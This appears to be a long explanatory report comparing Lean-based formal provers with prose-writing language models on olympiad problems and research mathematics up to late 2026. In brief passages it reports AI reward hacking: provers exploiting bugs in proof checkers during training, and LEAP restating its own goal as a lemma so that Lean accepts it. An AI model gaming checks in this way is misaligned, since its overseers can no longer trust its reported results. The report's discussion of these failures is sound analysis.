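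Research mathematics tends towards the other extreme. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) compares the published solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions with an unfinished formal version. The published solution has about 97 theorems, numbered formulas and definitions, while the formal version had 1,362 declarations, about 14 times as many.

### How rare a perfect reward can be

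Long proofs make rewards rare, because a checker gives no credit until the whole proof is complete. Suppose that 5% of a model's attempts at a problem contain the right idea, and that 2% of those become complete formal proofs. The share of attempts that earn a reward is

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000. A grader that rewards the idea would reward one attempt in 20.

In 64 attempts at the problem, the model has a 96% chance of earning at least one reward from the grader, but only a 6% chance of earning one from the checker. On most problems of this difficulty, the prover would get no reward in any of its attempts and so would learn nothing.

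A prover that gets each line right 99% of the time, and cannot go back to fix mistakes, would complete a 390-line proof about 2% of the time. It would complete a 2,054-line proof, the length of AxiomProver's, about once in a billion attempts.

The comparison should include the grader's mistakes. The hypothetical grader in the previous section accepted 90% of good attempts and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts here, it would reward 45 that have the right idea and about 48 that do not. The checker would reward one attempt, which would certainly be correct. The grader's 93 rewards are far more useful than the checker's one, unless its mistakes all reward the same kind of bad proof.

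Rewards can be much rarer than in this example. ByteDance reports that Seed-Prover, with no chance to correct its attempts, could prove problem 2 of the 2022 IMO only when given 8,192 separate tries. The problem is rated 15 on the MOHS difficulty scale, well below the hardest olympiad problems.

Developers have mostly dealt with rare rewards by changing the training problems. AlphaProof practised on hundreds of thousands of variations of each contest problem. For the later Seed-Prover 1.5, ByteDance Seed removed every problem that the starting model could not prove under any type of prompt, along with those it proved too often. The model's success rate on the remaining problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. This filtering keeps rewards frequent, but only by restricting training to problems the model can already sometimes solve.

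### Prose first, then Lean

Aristotle and Seed-Prover also raise the share of good ideas that become complete proofs. Both do much of their reasoning in prose, where their models have far more to draw on, and divide the formal work into lemmas, smaller results that together lead to the theorem.

Lemmas reduce the number of lines a prover has to write. If each line of the invented 390-line proof has a 99% chance of being correct, a prover that writes it in one piece needs about 50 attempts on average, or nearly 20,000 lines. If the proof is divided into ten 39-line lemmas and the checker examines each one separately, each attempt at a lemma succeeds about 68% of the time, and the prover keeps every lemma it finishes. It then needs about 15 attempts in total, or fewer than 600 lines. This roughly thirtyfold reduction depends on the model choosing lemmas that are true and lead to the theorem.

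Aristotle's language model first writes a proof in prose, rewrites it as a series of short lemmas, and translates the statement of each lemma into Lean. The model then corrects any errors Lean reports in these statements. A search program tries to prove the lemmas, and then the theorem, a few lines at a time. The model suggests the next lines, Lean returns the goals that remain, and the search concentrates on the hardest of them. The search also tries to prove the negation of each goal, so that it can drop false ones.

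If the theorem is still unproved, the model gets its list of lemmas back, marked to show which ones the search proved. It keeps those, adds new ones, and the cycle repeats. Aristotle also retrains on its own searches while it works on a problem, as AlphaProof did.

The cycle can fix a flawed plan. For problem 4 of the 2025 IMO, one of Aristotle's prose proofs confused a sequence that always decreases with one that decreases at some point. A grader might have missed this, because the text called both "decreasing". Aristotle repaired the error while translating the argument into Lean, and kept the main ideas.

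Seed-Prover reasons at length in prose, then writes a complete Lean file with the lemmas before the main theorem. Lean checks each lemma separately, and Seed-Prover saves the proved ones in a shared store. It then rewrites the file using Lean's error messages, the stored lemmas and a summary of its previous attempt. Seed-Prover solved the 2022 problem with 8 to 16 attempts, each revised up to 8 to 16 times. That is at most 256 files, at least 32 times fewer than the 8,192 tries the problem had otherwise taken.

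For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover starts by writing about 5,000 conjectures instead of planning a proof. A conjecture might be that an unknown function never takes the same value twice. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove each one, and after some days it has several thousand proved facts. It then uses a few hundred of the most promising to attempt the theorem. ByteDance argues that this lets Seed-Prover solve problems that its model cannot solve directly in prose. It solved problems 3 and 4 of the 2025 IMO this way, but the natural-language models had solved both within the contest's time limit.

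### Whether the costs shrink

Supporters of formal provers acknowledge these drawbacks. ByteDance Seed's paper on Seed-Prover 1.5 says formal proof imposes "a heavy performance tax" but argues that it is still worth pursuing, because Lean lets a model explore freely and learn from feedback that is always correct. On this view, the drawbacks are engineering problems that will shrink, while a checker will be as reliable on a very hard proof as on an easy one.

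The computing costs did fall quickly. In July 2025, ByteDance's prover used 18 days of computing on an H20, an Nvidia chip, for each problem in PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems in Lean, and solved 50% of them. By December, Seed-Prover 1.5 used 10 and solved 88%. AlphaProof had used about 500 TPU-days per problem to solve 56%, although the chips differ and its test covered only 189 of the problems. ByteDance also ran the new prover on the 2025 IMO problems:

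| Problem | Seed-Prover, July 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A week | 16.5 hours |
| 3 | Three days | 5 hours |
| 4 | Three days | 8 hours |
| 5 | Up to a day | 1 hour |

The solutions had been public for months by December, though ByteDance says neither the solutions nor the problems could have reached the training data. Problem 1 alone still took nearly twice the nine hours contestants get for all six problems.

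The shortage of Lean text is easing too. *OProver* (2026) describes a Lean training collection of 51.8 billion tokens, about ten thousand times as many as in the Mathlib proofs that AlphaProof learned from. That ratio overstates the growth in proofs, because the new total also includes prompts and models' written reasoning. Provers are also helping to fill gaps in Mathlib. Aristotle, for example, proved several standard theorems during its training that the library lacked. AxiomProver solved a Putnam geometry problem without a geometry program, although Axiom still expects most geometry problems to be hard to write in Lean.

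Proof length has improved less. *Lean Census* (2026) examined large libraries of Lean written by AI and found that the median proof was 22 to 49 tokens long, compared with 10 to 17 in human-written libraries. According to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), OpenAI's Lean library also departs from Mathlib's conventions in every area of mathematics they share. Long, unconventional proofs are still correct, but they take more computing to produce, and a model trained on them may learn to write similar proofs.

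A checker can guarantee that a proof is correct, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem. When ByteDance tried Seed-Prover 1.5 on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of its proofs were of trivial or simplified versions of the problems because the Lean statements were wrong.

A formal checker also can't determine whether a proof plan is good. Seed-Prover 1.5, one of the most successful formal provers, starts from a prose proof, as Aristotle does, and a second model turns it into an outline of lemmas in Lean. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the lemmas, but not that the lemmas are true or easier to prove than the theorem. ByteDance therefore rewarded the second model only when Lean accepted the outline and a grader model, which can make mistakes, gave it a high score.

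This reliance on prose also limits how far a prover can get ahead of natural-language models. A prover that gets its ideas from a language model will usually solve a problem only when that model can sometimes find the right approach, and the prover then also has to write the proof in Lean. The checker helps most when the model rarely finds a good plan. On five of the 2025 IMO problems, the best natural-language models were right often enough to do without a checker. On the sixth, where the checker should have helped most, the provers did not find a proof either.

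## Whether the order came from the method or from the effort behind it

The extra work of writing Lean could explain why the provers came second in 2025, but so could differences between the companies that entered. OpenAI and Google, two of the richest developers of general models, entered systems that write prose. The formal entries came from ByteDance, which is also rich, and from Harmonic, a start-up. No company published 2025 results for both kinds of system, so the results may reflect differences between companies as much as differences between methods.

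### Why OpenAI and Google chose prose

OpenAI declined to compete in Lean because, as Noam Brown put it in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, it was working on general reasoning "without the constraints of Lean". His reason concerns the purpose of the research. Nothing in his posts suggests that OpenAI had built a strong formal prover, compared it with a natural-language model and found the natural-language model more likely to win.

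Google's choice is more informative because it had both a formal prover and a natural-language model. A year after AlphaProof came close to gold, the company entered Gemini instead. Luong and Lockhart reported that Gemini needed neither hand translation nor extra days. Google has not explained why it left AlphaProof out, and Patrick Massot's account of the team's reasons is hearsay.

Spending alone can't explain why natural-language models overtook formal provers between the summers of 2024 and 2025. General models almost certainly had more money behind them than provers in 2024 too, yet the prover was far ahead that year. Google also gave AlphaProof substantial computing resources, using about 180,000 TPU-days to translate its exercises and train on them.

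As far as outsiders can tell, the change was in how the companies trained general models. Alexander Wei credited progress on tasks whose results are hard to verify. Asher, writing on the forum a day after OpenAI's announcement, inferred that the model could check its own work much more precisely than earlier ones, which suggested a better algorithm or a less sparse reward. Brown said that few people had believed in Wei's idea, so OpenAI probably had not committed a large part of its budget to it, although the project could build on a general model that had already cost a great deal.

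The formal teams also had help that the prose teams lacked. They had extra days and problems translated by hand, and Harmonic may have given its prover, Aristotle, the answers. Meiburg (2025) shared the company's proofs in *Harmonic*, and Joseph Myers replied that the announcement video seemed to show formal statements with the answers already filled in. He asked whether he had understood correctly. If he had, Aristotle did not have to find the answers to four of the five problems it solved.

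### AxiomProver at the Putnam

Later contests are a better test, because by then more companies had put serious work into provers. On 6 December 2025, an official proctor gave Axiom each half of the Putnam problems after that half of the exam had begun. Its prover, AxiomProver, proved eight of the 12 problems in Lean before the exam ended and the other four in the following days.

Putnam graders did not mark these proofs, but anyone can check them. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* supplies the files and a command that runs SafeVerify, a tool that checks whether a submitted proof proves the intended statement. A person still has to judge whether the formal statements match the exam problems.

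The same page lists between 43 and 518 minutes of work per problem. These can't be elapsed times from when each problem arrived, because B1 and B5 are listed at 270 and 354 minutes and counted as solved during the exam, but their half of the exam lasted only three hours. Perhaps the figures add up the work of several agents working in parallel. Axiom's claim to have solved eight problems in exam time therefore rests on its word, though the correctness of the proofs does not.

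Axiom's mathematicians had not expected two of the eight. One, A3, is a game in which players take turns changing a digit in a string and may never repeat a string. The second player has a winning strategy that does not depend on the game's history, so there is little to keep track of in Lean, and Axiom admits to some luck. The other, B1, is a geometry problem. In the forum thread *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (Zhao, 2026), Myers argued that solving geometry problems without a special engine is a useful sign of general methods, because most of mathematics has no special engine either. He added that school geometry is still close to the core of Mathlib, so success there does not guarantee success in areas further from it.

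The prover also solved A6, a divisibility problem that had defeated nearly all of Axiom's staff. One of them identified the right area of number theory and the right idea but could not complete the argument. On B4, by contrast, a staff member found a proof that fits in one picture, while the prover wrote 1,061 lines of case-by-case bookkeeping. Axiom concludes that nobody yet has a theory of what makes a problem hard for a machine. A ranking of the two routes may therefore depend a good deal on which problems a contest contains.

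Five months after natural-language models won olympiad gold, a formal prover solved two thirds of a new and very hard exam in the time students get. In July, Seed-Prover had needed three days to solve four olympiad problems. The two contests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the provers were clearly closing the gap.

### Perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad

The 2026 IMO exams took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. Axiom had posted Lean proofs of all six problems by 17 July. Two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on 22 July: Huawei, for its Celia system, and RedNote, which runs the social network Xiaohongshu, for its dots-note-3.0 model.

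In *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, Richard Chen (2026) called RedNote's model the first AI model with a perfect score. The company, quoted in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, claimed only that no large language model had done this before "under the IMO's official judging process". That claim doesn't conflict with Axiom's proofs five days earlier. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks.

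According to The Standard, companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit within a time limit. RedNote said that it allowed no human intervention and that the IMO's organizers graded its solutions. Van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, adds that the entrant was a branch of the model inside a larger system, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The model RedNote released in August is a different version. The description of the system doesn't specify whether one of those tools was a proof checker. If one was, the score should not be credited to natural-language reasoning alone.

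Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5, a general model, is the most fully described. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved the problems without any tools or surrounding system, so it had no proof checker. It wrote four independent solutions to each problem, with a limit of 256,000 tokens per attempt. For one solution, the model ran out of tokens and the team tried again with a lower setting for how much it thinks.

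Three models (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two of Anthropic's own) then judged every solution against a marking scheme that another model had written and the team had checked. They accepted all 24. Human experts marked the first solution to each problem and gave each seven points, for a total of 42. These experts worked for Anthropic's test and were not the IMO's coordinators, and only models judged the other 18 solutions. Still, nobody picked the best of many attempts, whereas in 2025 public models missed bronze even with a tournament among 32 drafts.

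| System | Language of the proofs | Result | Conditions | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | Lean | All six problems proved | Proofs public by the day after the second exam | Lean's proof checker |
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | Prose, with unnamed tools | 42 | Time limit; no human help; a special system around the model | IMO organizers |
| Huawei's Celia | Presumably prose | 42 | Problems released after the students' exam; time limit | Score announced by Huawei |
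| Claude Opus 5 | Prose | 42 | No tools; token limit, with one solution retried after an attempt ran out | Human experts for six solutions, three models for all 24 |

NVIDIA's system, which officially scored 30 points, also wrote its proofs in prose. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the olympiad problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported 42 points for each. In *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, which makes a coding assistant, extended the test to cheaper models. Its graders did not know which model had written each proof, and they had Lean solutions for comparison. Cline warns that small changes to the prompt or the number of retries can shift such scores.

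In 2026, the first formal result was announced five days before the first natural-language one. That gap is poor evidence about ability, as was the nine-day gap between OpenAI's announcement and Harmonic's in 2025. A team can publish a Lean proof as soon as the checker accepts it, but people have to mark a prose proof first. The IMO also ran until 20 July, and companies that cooperate with it have reason to wait until after the students' ceremony.

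Several systems of both kinds, formal provers and natural-language models, now solve the whole olympiad paper, so the olympiad can no longer show which kind is stronger.

### General models that write Lean

An experiment from Google comes closer to separating the method from the model. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether a general model could become a good formal prover without special training in proving. Thang Luong and Edward Lockhart, who had announced Gemini's prose gold a year earlier, co-wrote the paper.

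Kung and colleagues used Lean-IMO-Bench, a new benchmark for which Lean experts translated the 60 olympiad-style problems of IMO-ProofBench by hand. They first had Gemini 3.1 Pro attempt each problem 128 times, writing a complete Lean proof in one go each time. It solved seven of the 60 problems at least once, which they describe as under 10%, though it is nearly 12%. About 2% of all attempts succeeded. Giving the model a correct prose proof to translate did not raise the number of problems solved, so its difficulty was mostly with writing Lean.

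LEAP uses the same model within a larger procedure. For each goal, the model writes a prose argument, translates it into Lean, and revises the code using Lean's error messages. If this fails, it drafts a plan that reduces the goal to smaller lemmas, and Lean checks that the lemmas together imply the goal. Gemini then judges whether the lemmas are easier than the original goal and likely to help prove it. Only plans that pass both checks go into a shared record, and the procedure starts again on each lemma. A goal may have several plans, and a lemma proved for one can be used in the others.

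LEAP solved 42 of the 60 problems, or 70%, with two runs per problem. Aristotle, which had solved five problems at the 2025 IMO, solved 48%.

| System | What it uses | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Small model trained for Lean, 128 attempts | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model, 128 attempts | 6 | 1 | 12% |
| Hilbert | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Goedel-Prover-V2 | 11 | 2 | 22% |
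| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 | 33% |
| Aristotle | General reasoning with specialized Lean parts | 23 | 6 | 48% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini as discussion partner | 23 | 13 | 60% |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 | 70% |

In this table, LEAP and one version of Numina-Lean-Agent both ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but LEAP solved about twice as many problems, so the procedure around the model matters a great deal. The choice of general model matters too, since Numina-Lean-Agent did much better with Claude Opus 4.5 as its main model than with Gemini alone. Neither system had special training for Lean, yet the stronger procedures beat the small specialized model by a wide margin.

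Smaller tests show that LEAP gained from Lean's feedback, reusable lemmas and a reviewer. Gemini solved 36.6% of the basic problems with one attempt and up to 20 rounds of feedback from Lean, compared with 20% with 128 separate attempts. The same feedback did not help Goedel-Prover-V2. Storing lemmas where every plan could reuse them raised LEAP's score on the advanced problems from 40% to 56.7%. On the hardest Putnam problem, LEAP succeeded within two runs, but without the reviewer it failed all eight times. In one of those failures, it unfolded a definition, folded it back up and proposed the original goal as a new lemma, which Lean accepted because any statement implies itself.

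The comparison with Aristotle is less controlled, because nobody equalized the computing and Aristotle's paper appeared in 2025, while LEAP ran on a 2026 model. Geometry does not explain LEAP's lead, though. Both systems solved almost none of the 14 geometry problems in Lean, and LEAP still led by 40 to 28 on the other 46.

Dang and colleagues tested their prose procedure with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same advanced problems as LEAP. It scored 87.6%, against LEAP's 56.7%. The prose score came from an automatic grader and can include partial credit, and the amounts of computing differed, but this is about as close as published work comes to the same model attempting the same problems in both prose and Lean. LEAP's failure on seven of the eight advanced geometry problems accounts for 23 of the 31 percentage points between the scores, so much of Lean's remaining disadvantage at this level seems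 to lie in geometry.

### Better route, short gap or merger

People who think prose is the better route can point to that gap and to Claude Opus 5. Without tools, this general model wrote 24 olympiad proofs that its judges accepted, while another general model could hardly write a Lean proof in one attempt. Prose is clearly the cheaper route for a company that wants contest results as a by-product of a general model. But this is weaker evidence that prose can solve more problems than formal proof, since AxiomProver solved all six problems within about two days of the first exam, and LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem in its test.

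The record is also consistent with the two approaches being only months apart. A formal prover was ahead in July 2024, natural-language models were ahead in July 2025, and both had reached the top of the scale by July 2026. One summer's results were not enough to conclude in 2024 that formal methods were a year ahead, or in 2025 that they had lost. But this does not explain the order, and the two kinds of system did not improve separately.

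The provers caught up partly by using the general models that had beaten them. LEAP relies entirely on Gemini for its reasoning, and the best provers now plan in prose. AxiomProver also accepts problems in prose, which it translates into Lean and proves (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). Myers had allowed for systems that mix prose and Lean in July 2025. He asked that formal provers share common statements, but exempted systems that take questions and give answers in prose and use Lean only in between.

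Developers of general models have also adopted Lean. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that OpenAI used an internal version of its Astra model on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each and published Lean versions alongside the results. Willison points out that it did not say how many other problems it spent money on without making progress. LEAP produced Lean proofs of nine problems posed by Paul Erdős, but Kung and colleagues chose those nine because another Google system, AlphaProof Nexus, had already solved them.

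The two approaches are best described as having merged in 2026, which also suggests an explanation for the order in 2025. General reasoning ability was decisive, and a model can use it in prose straight away but needs a good procedure around it to use it in Lean. OpenAI and Google had models with that ability by the summer of 2025, but strong procedures for Lean came some months later. Effort mattered because it went into general models, which both approaches came to rely on. If Google had spent the same year on AlphaProof alone, it might well have won gold in Lean, but the evidence gives little reason to think it would have done so sooner.

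### What would settle it

The most direct test would give one general model a set of new problems and the same number of tokens in each of three conditions: prose with a grader model, Lean with the checker, and prose with Lean as an optional tool. If prose is the better method, it should lead at both small and large budgets. If provers only needed time, the Lean condition should catch up as the procedures improve, without a bigger budget. If the two methods are merging, the model should do best when it can use both.

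The comparison would need harder problems than the IMO's, and many more of them. If one system solves 85% of problems of some kind and another solves 70%, the weaker one would still tie or win on a six-problem paper about 39% of the time. Myers suggested on the Putnam thread that several systems each make many independent attempts at every problem, which would also show how often each system finds a given approach. Every formal system would need the same statements, with the answers left out, and coordinators would have to mark the prose proofs without knowing their source.

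A different experiment would remove the checker from training. Kung and colleagues did not train Gemini on Lean, but its earlier training had certainly included Lean, and they do not say whether it had been rewarded for checked proofs. A developer could train two copies of a model identically, except that one is also rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts, and then compare their prose proofs. If the copies did equally well, the Lean rewards would not have helped with prose. If the copy with Lean rewards wrote better prose proofs, formal verification would deserve part of the credit for the natural-language success. Google has the checked proofs, the general model and the people from both teams, so it could run this comparison, but it has not published one.

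## What the outcome implies for forecasts about formal verification

Most people who backed formal provers cared about more than the olympiad. Some thought machines would become good at mathematics by writing checked proofs, while others thought only that a checker was a useful source of rewards in training. Still others expected checking to matter later, when machines would write proofs too long for anyone to read, or hoped to use the same tools to prove that software and AI systems behave as intended. These claims don't depend on one another, and the 2025 olympiad tested some of them much better than others.

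| Claim about formal proof | Does the 2025 outcome count against it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It is the road to mathematical ability | Yes, strongly | Models reaching the same level without it, as happened in 2025 |
| It is a useful training signal | Only slightly | Two copies of a model, with and without rewards from Lean, doing equally well |
| It will certify results too long for people to check | No | Mathematicians accepting very long machine proofs on the word of grader models |
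| It can give guarantees about software and AI systems | No | Systems with proofs of safety failing because their specifications left something out |

### Ability and training

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Jason Rute recalled in the forum thread started by Asher that a "huge selling point" of Lean in 2024 had been that nothing else did well at the IMO. That stopped being true in July 2025. Even if Google used AlphaProof's proofs somewhere in training, later systems reached the same score without a checker. A weaker case for Lean still holds, because AlphaProof learned a great deal from checked proofs and no other system could match it for about a year.

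The outcome is much weaker evidence about whether a checker is useful in training, since a model that won gold without Lean rewards might have won it more easily with them. Asher took the result as a sign that researchers working on Lean provers were not getting enough out of the checker's feedback, and expected the field to move from training specialized Lean models to giving general models Lean as a tool. LEAP's results a year later fit that view.

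Rute added that developers of formal provers also need rewards that a checker can't supply, for tasks such as translating problems, correcting faulty formal statements and splitting a theorem into lemmas. OpenAI's apparent success with hard-to-verify tasks was therefore good news for formal provers too.

A checker's signal is also only as reliable as the set-up around it. Before the contest, Joseph Myers noted in the thread started by Jiang that AIs in training can discover bugs in the process that verifies their proofs. A prover that earns rewards from such a bug will learn to exploit it. Developers can at least fix the bug and recheck every stored proof, which is harder when a grader model tends to accept readable but wrong arguments.

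### Would anyone read the proof?

A few hours after OpenAI's announcement on 19 July 2025, people in Jiang's thread began discussing what would happen if such a model worked on open problems. Chris Birkbeck wanted to see it try a public collection of conjectures stated in Lean. Rute asked whether Birkbeck would read a claimed solution written in English. Rute thought this was the next test for natural-language systems, which would have to either be right often enough to be worth reading or filter out their own wrong answers.

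Martin Dvořák answered only "No." Birkbeck would not spend more than about ten minutes on such a proof, even of something important. Junyan Xu generally trusted Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs and thought its mistakes were honest and could be corrected, but Birkbeck had found that it made up plausible theorems and references on open questions. Kelly Davis wanted both a Lean proof, which would be authoritative, and an English one for people who don't read Lean. Shreyas Srinivas objected to the arrangement, arguing that a tool should produce output its users can verify without doing the work themselves.

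Jiang was willing to read the first solution, but wasn't sure about reading a second if the first was wrong. That is reasonable. If reading a proof takes a day and one proof in 20 is correct, a reader spends 20 days for each correct result. If nine in ten are correct, the reader spends a little over a day, and a formal check saves very little time.

That is the sceptics' best argument, and it was stronger by 2026. General models were writing olympiad proofs that graders accepted every time, and they had also become useful for checking other people's proofs. On 20 November 2026 the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems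 in the draft, found with the help of AI models. The paper mentions no formalization of the draft.

Sceptics also argue that correctness is not what mathematicians mainly want. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), a post by seven experts in formalization, gives two examples. The company Math, Inc. used AI to finish a formal proof of the sphere-packing theorem that another team was already working on. That team tried to clean up the AI's code but found it easier to throw it away and start again. Anthropic's Claude later formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, and the experts think this code probably has little lasting value either. Nobody seriously doubted either theorem, so a formal proof is useful mainly if people can build on it, and the experts think a bad formalization of known results is worse than none.

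Defenders of formal proof reply that machines will write far more mathematics than people can read. OpenAI released 722 papers in a single batch in October 2026. An expert who needed a week for each would take about 14 years to read them all. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", in which nobody can personally check every result they rely on.

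Errors also accumulate when proofs depend on one another. If a proof uses 100 earlier results, each with a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% each, it is about 90%. A wrong lemma doesn't always ruin the theorem that uses it, but an error rate that is fine for one paper becomes a serious problem in a long chain of them.

OpenAI's batch offers some evidence for both sides. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard reports that OpenAI had retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and that none of the three had come with Lean code. That is under 1% of the roughly 400 papers without such code, which is impressive for prose proofs. But nobody had carefully checked most of those papers by then, so more of them are probably wrong.

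Mathematicians wanted formal checks of their work before AI could write long proofs. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, was not certain of one of his own arguments and asked Buzzard whether it could be put into Lean. Such a check then took a team of people. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) now gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. Buzzard wrote in his introduction to the post that in 2024 he would probably not have believed it. Because a formal check now takes so little effort, it can be worth doing even when it is not necessary.

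### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it only as 17 million lines of Lean code, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

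Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude but did not publish it because it had passed 250,000 pages, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. Defenders of formal proof had predicted this situation, and the formal check took about a day.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) follows four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

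1. Does the formal statement match the famous one? Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported file.
3. Does it prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same.
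4. Could the proof exploit a flaw in the checker? Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Lean's own checker turned out to have a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. But there are several checkers, and a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have to exploit a flaw they all share to get past every one. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, also come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they never accept a false proof. In 2026, grader models from different companies gave too much credit to the same olympiad proofs. The checkers, by contrast, have much less room for shared mistakes because they all apply one short list of rules.

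The argument seems to have started in ordinary mathematical language. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the matching situation for the real problem, after which Claude got far ahead of him. His example of Claude's contribution is the suggestion that, for a sum over prime powers up to X, a chain of constructions called theta lifts should have length √X. A mathematician could make that suggestion at a blackboard, and Alpöge mentions the formalization separately, as something he and Claude had "also" done.

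It is less clear how much of the detail Claude worked out in prose before writing it in Lean. With a proof this long, checking pieces in Lean along the way would have been the obvious way to avoid building on a mistake. But nothing in the account supports the idea that a machine would discover its best mathematics by searching through lines of formal proof.

The formal version then made it possible to shorten the proof quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves the same five theorems, word for word, and that six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. After every change, a program could check that the proof still held, whereas someone cutting a prose proof so heavily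 would worry about removing a necessary step.

Volunteers also used the result immediately, combining it with an existing formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors already known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions and proves none of them outright. Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists three results from the same day in order of how "digested" they were, with this one last.

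The sceptics were right that a certificate would leave mathematicians wanting an explanation, but checking was necessary here. Without the Lean code, Alpöge would have had a quarter of a million pages that no referee could read, and fallible grader models would have been a poor substitute.

### When the paper and the code differ

The Riemann proof was easy to certify in one respect, because Mathlib already contained the statement and there was no paper to compare with the code. Most AI results come as a paper with Lean code attached, and readers may assume that the code proves what the paper claims.

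In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, have solutions that blow up in finite time. Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible and say there is little doubt about the result because of the Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they do not match. In one lemma, the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The Lean proof also uses a different estimate.

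Bastounis and colleagues use a small example to show why a successful check can't rule out an error in OpenAI's paper, though they don't claim the paper is wrong. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this, based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but the one they had given ChatGPT was still wrong.

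They also prove that faithful translation of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often models mistranslate ordinary papers. In practice, a paper can still need a referee after Lean has confirmed that its theorem is true.

Lean code that accompanies a paper does not always cover its main theorem. Buzzard counted 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them, about one in eight, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader could wrongly assume that "checked in Lean" meant the main theorem had been checked.

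A formal check adds most when an AI's result contradicts what experts expect and they can't test it. Suppose an AI proved that no algorithm can solve a certain problem in fewer than some number of steps, when most researchers had expected faster algorithms to exist. Running programs couldn't test this, because the claim covers every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. A formal check would add much more there than it does for Fermat's Last Theorem, although a person would still have to check that the formal definitions of an algorithm and a step are the usual ones.

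### Guarantees about software and AI systems

The order of the 2025 medals has almost no bearing on whether formal proof can make software or AI systems safe. Olympiad problems state precisely what to prove, but nobody has written such a statement for most software.

Formal proofs have taken less time and human work since 2025. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 years of human work. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. According to Anthropic, the only mathematics or Lean that people wrote for it was the one-line statement of the theorem.

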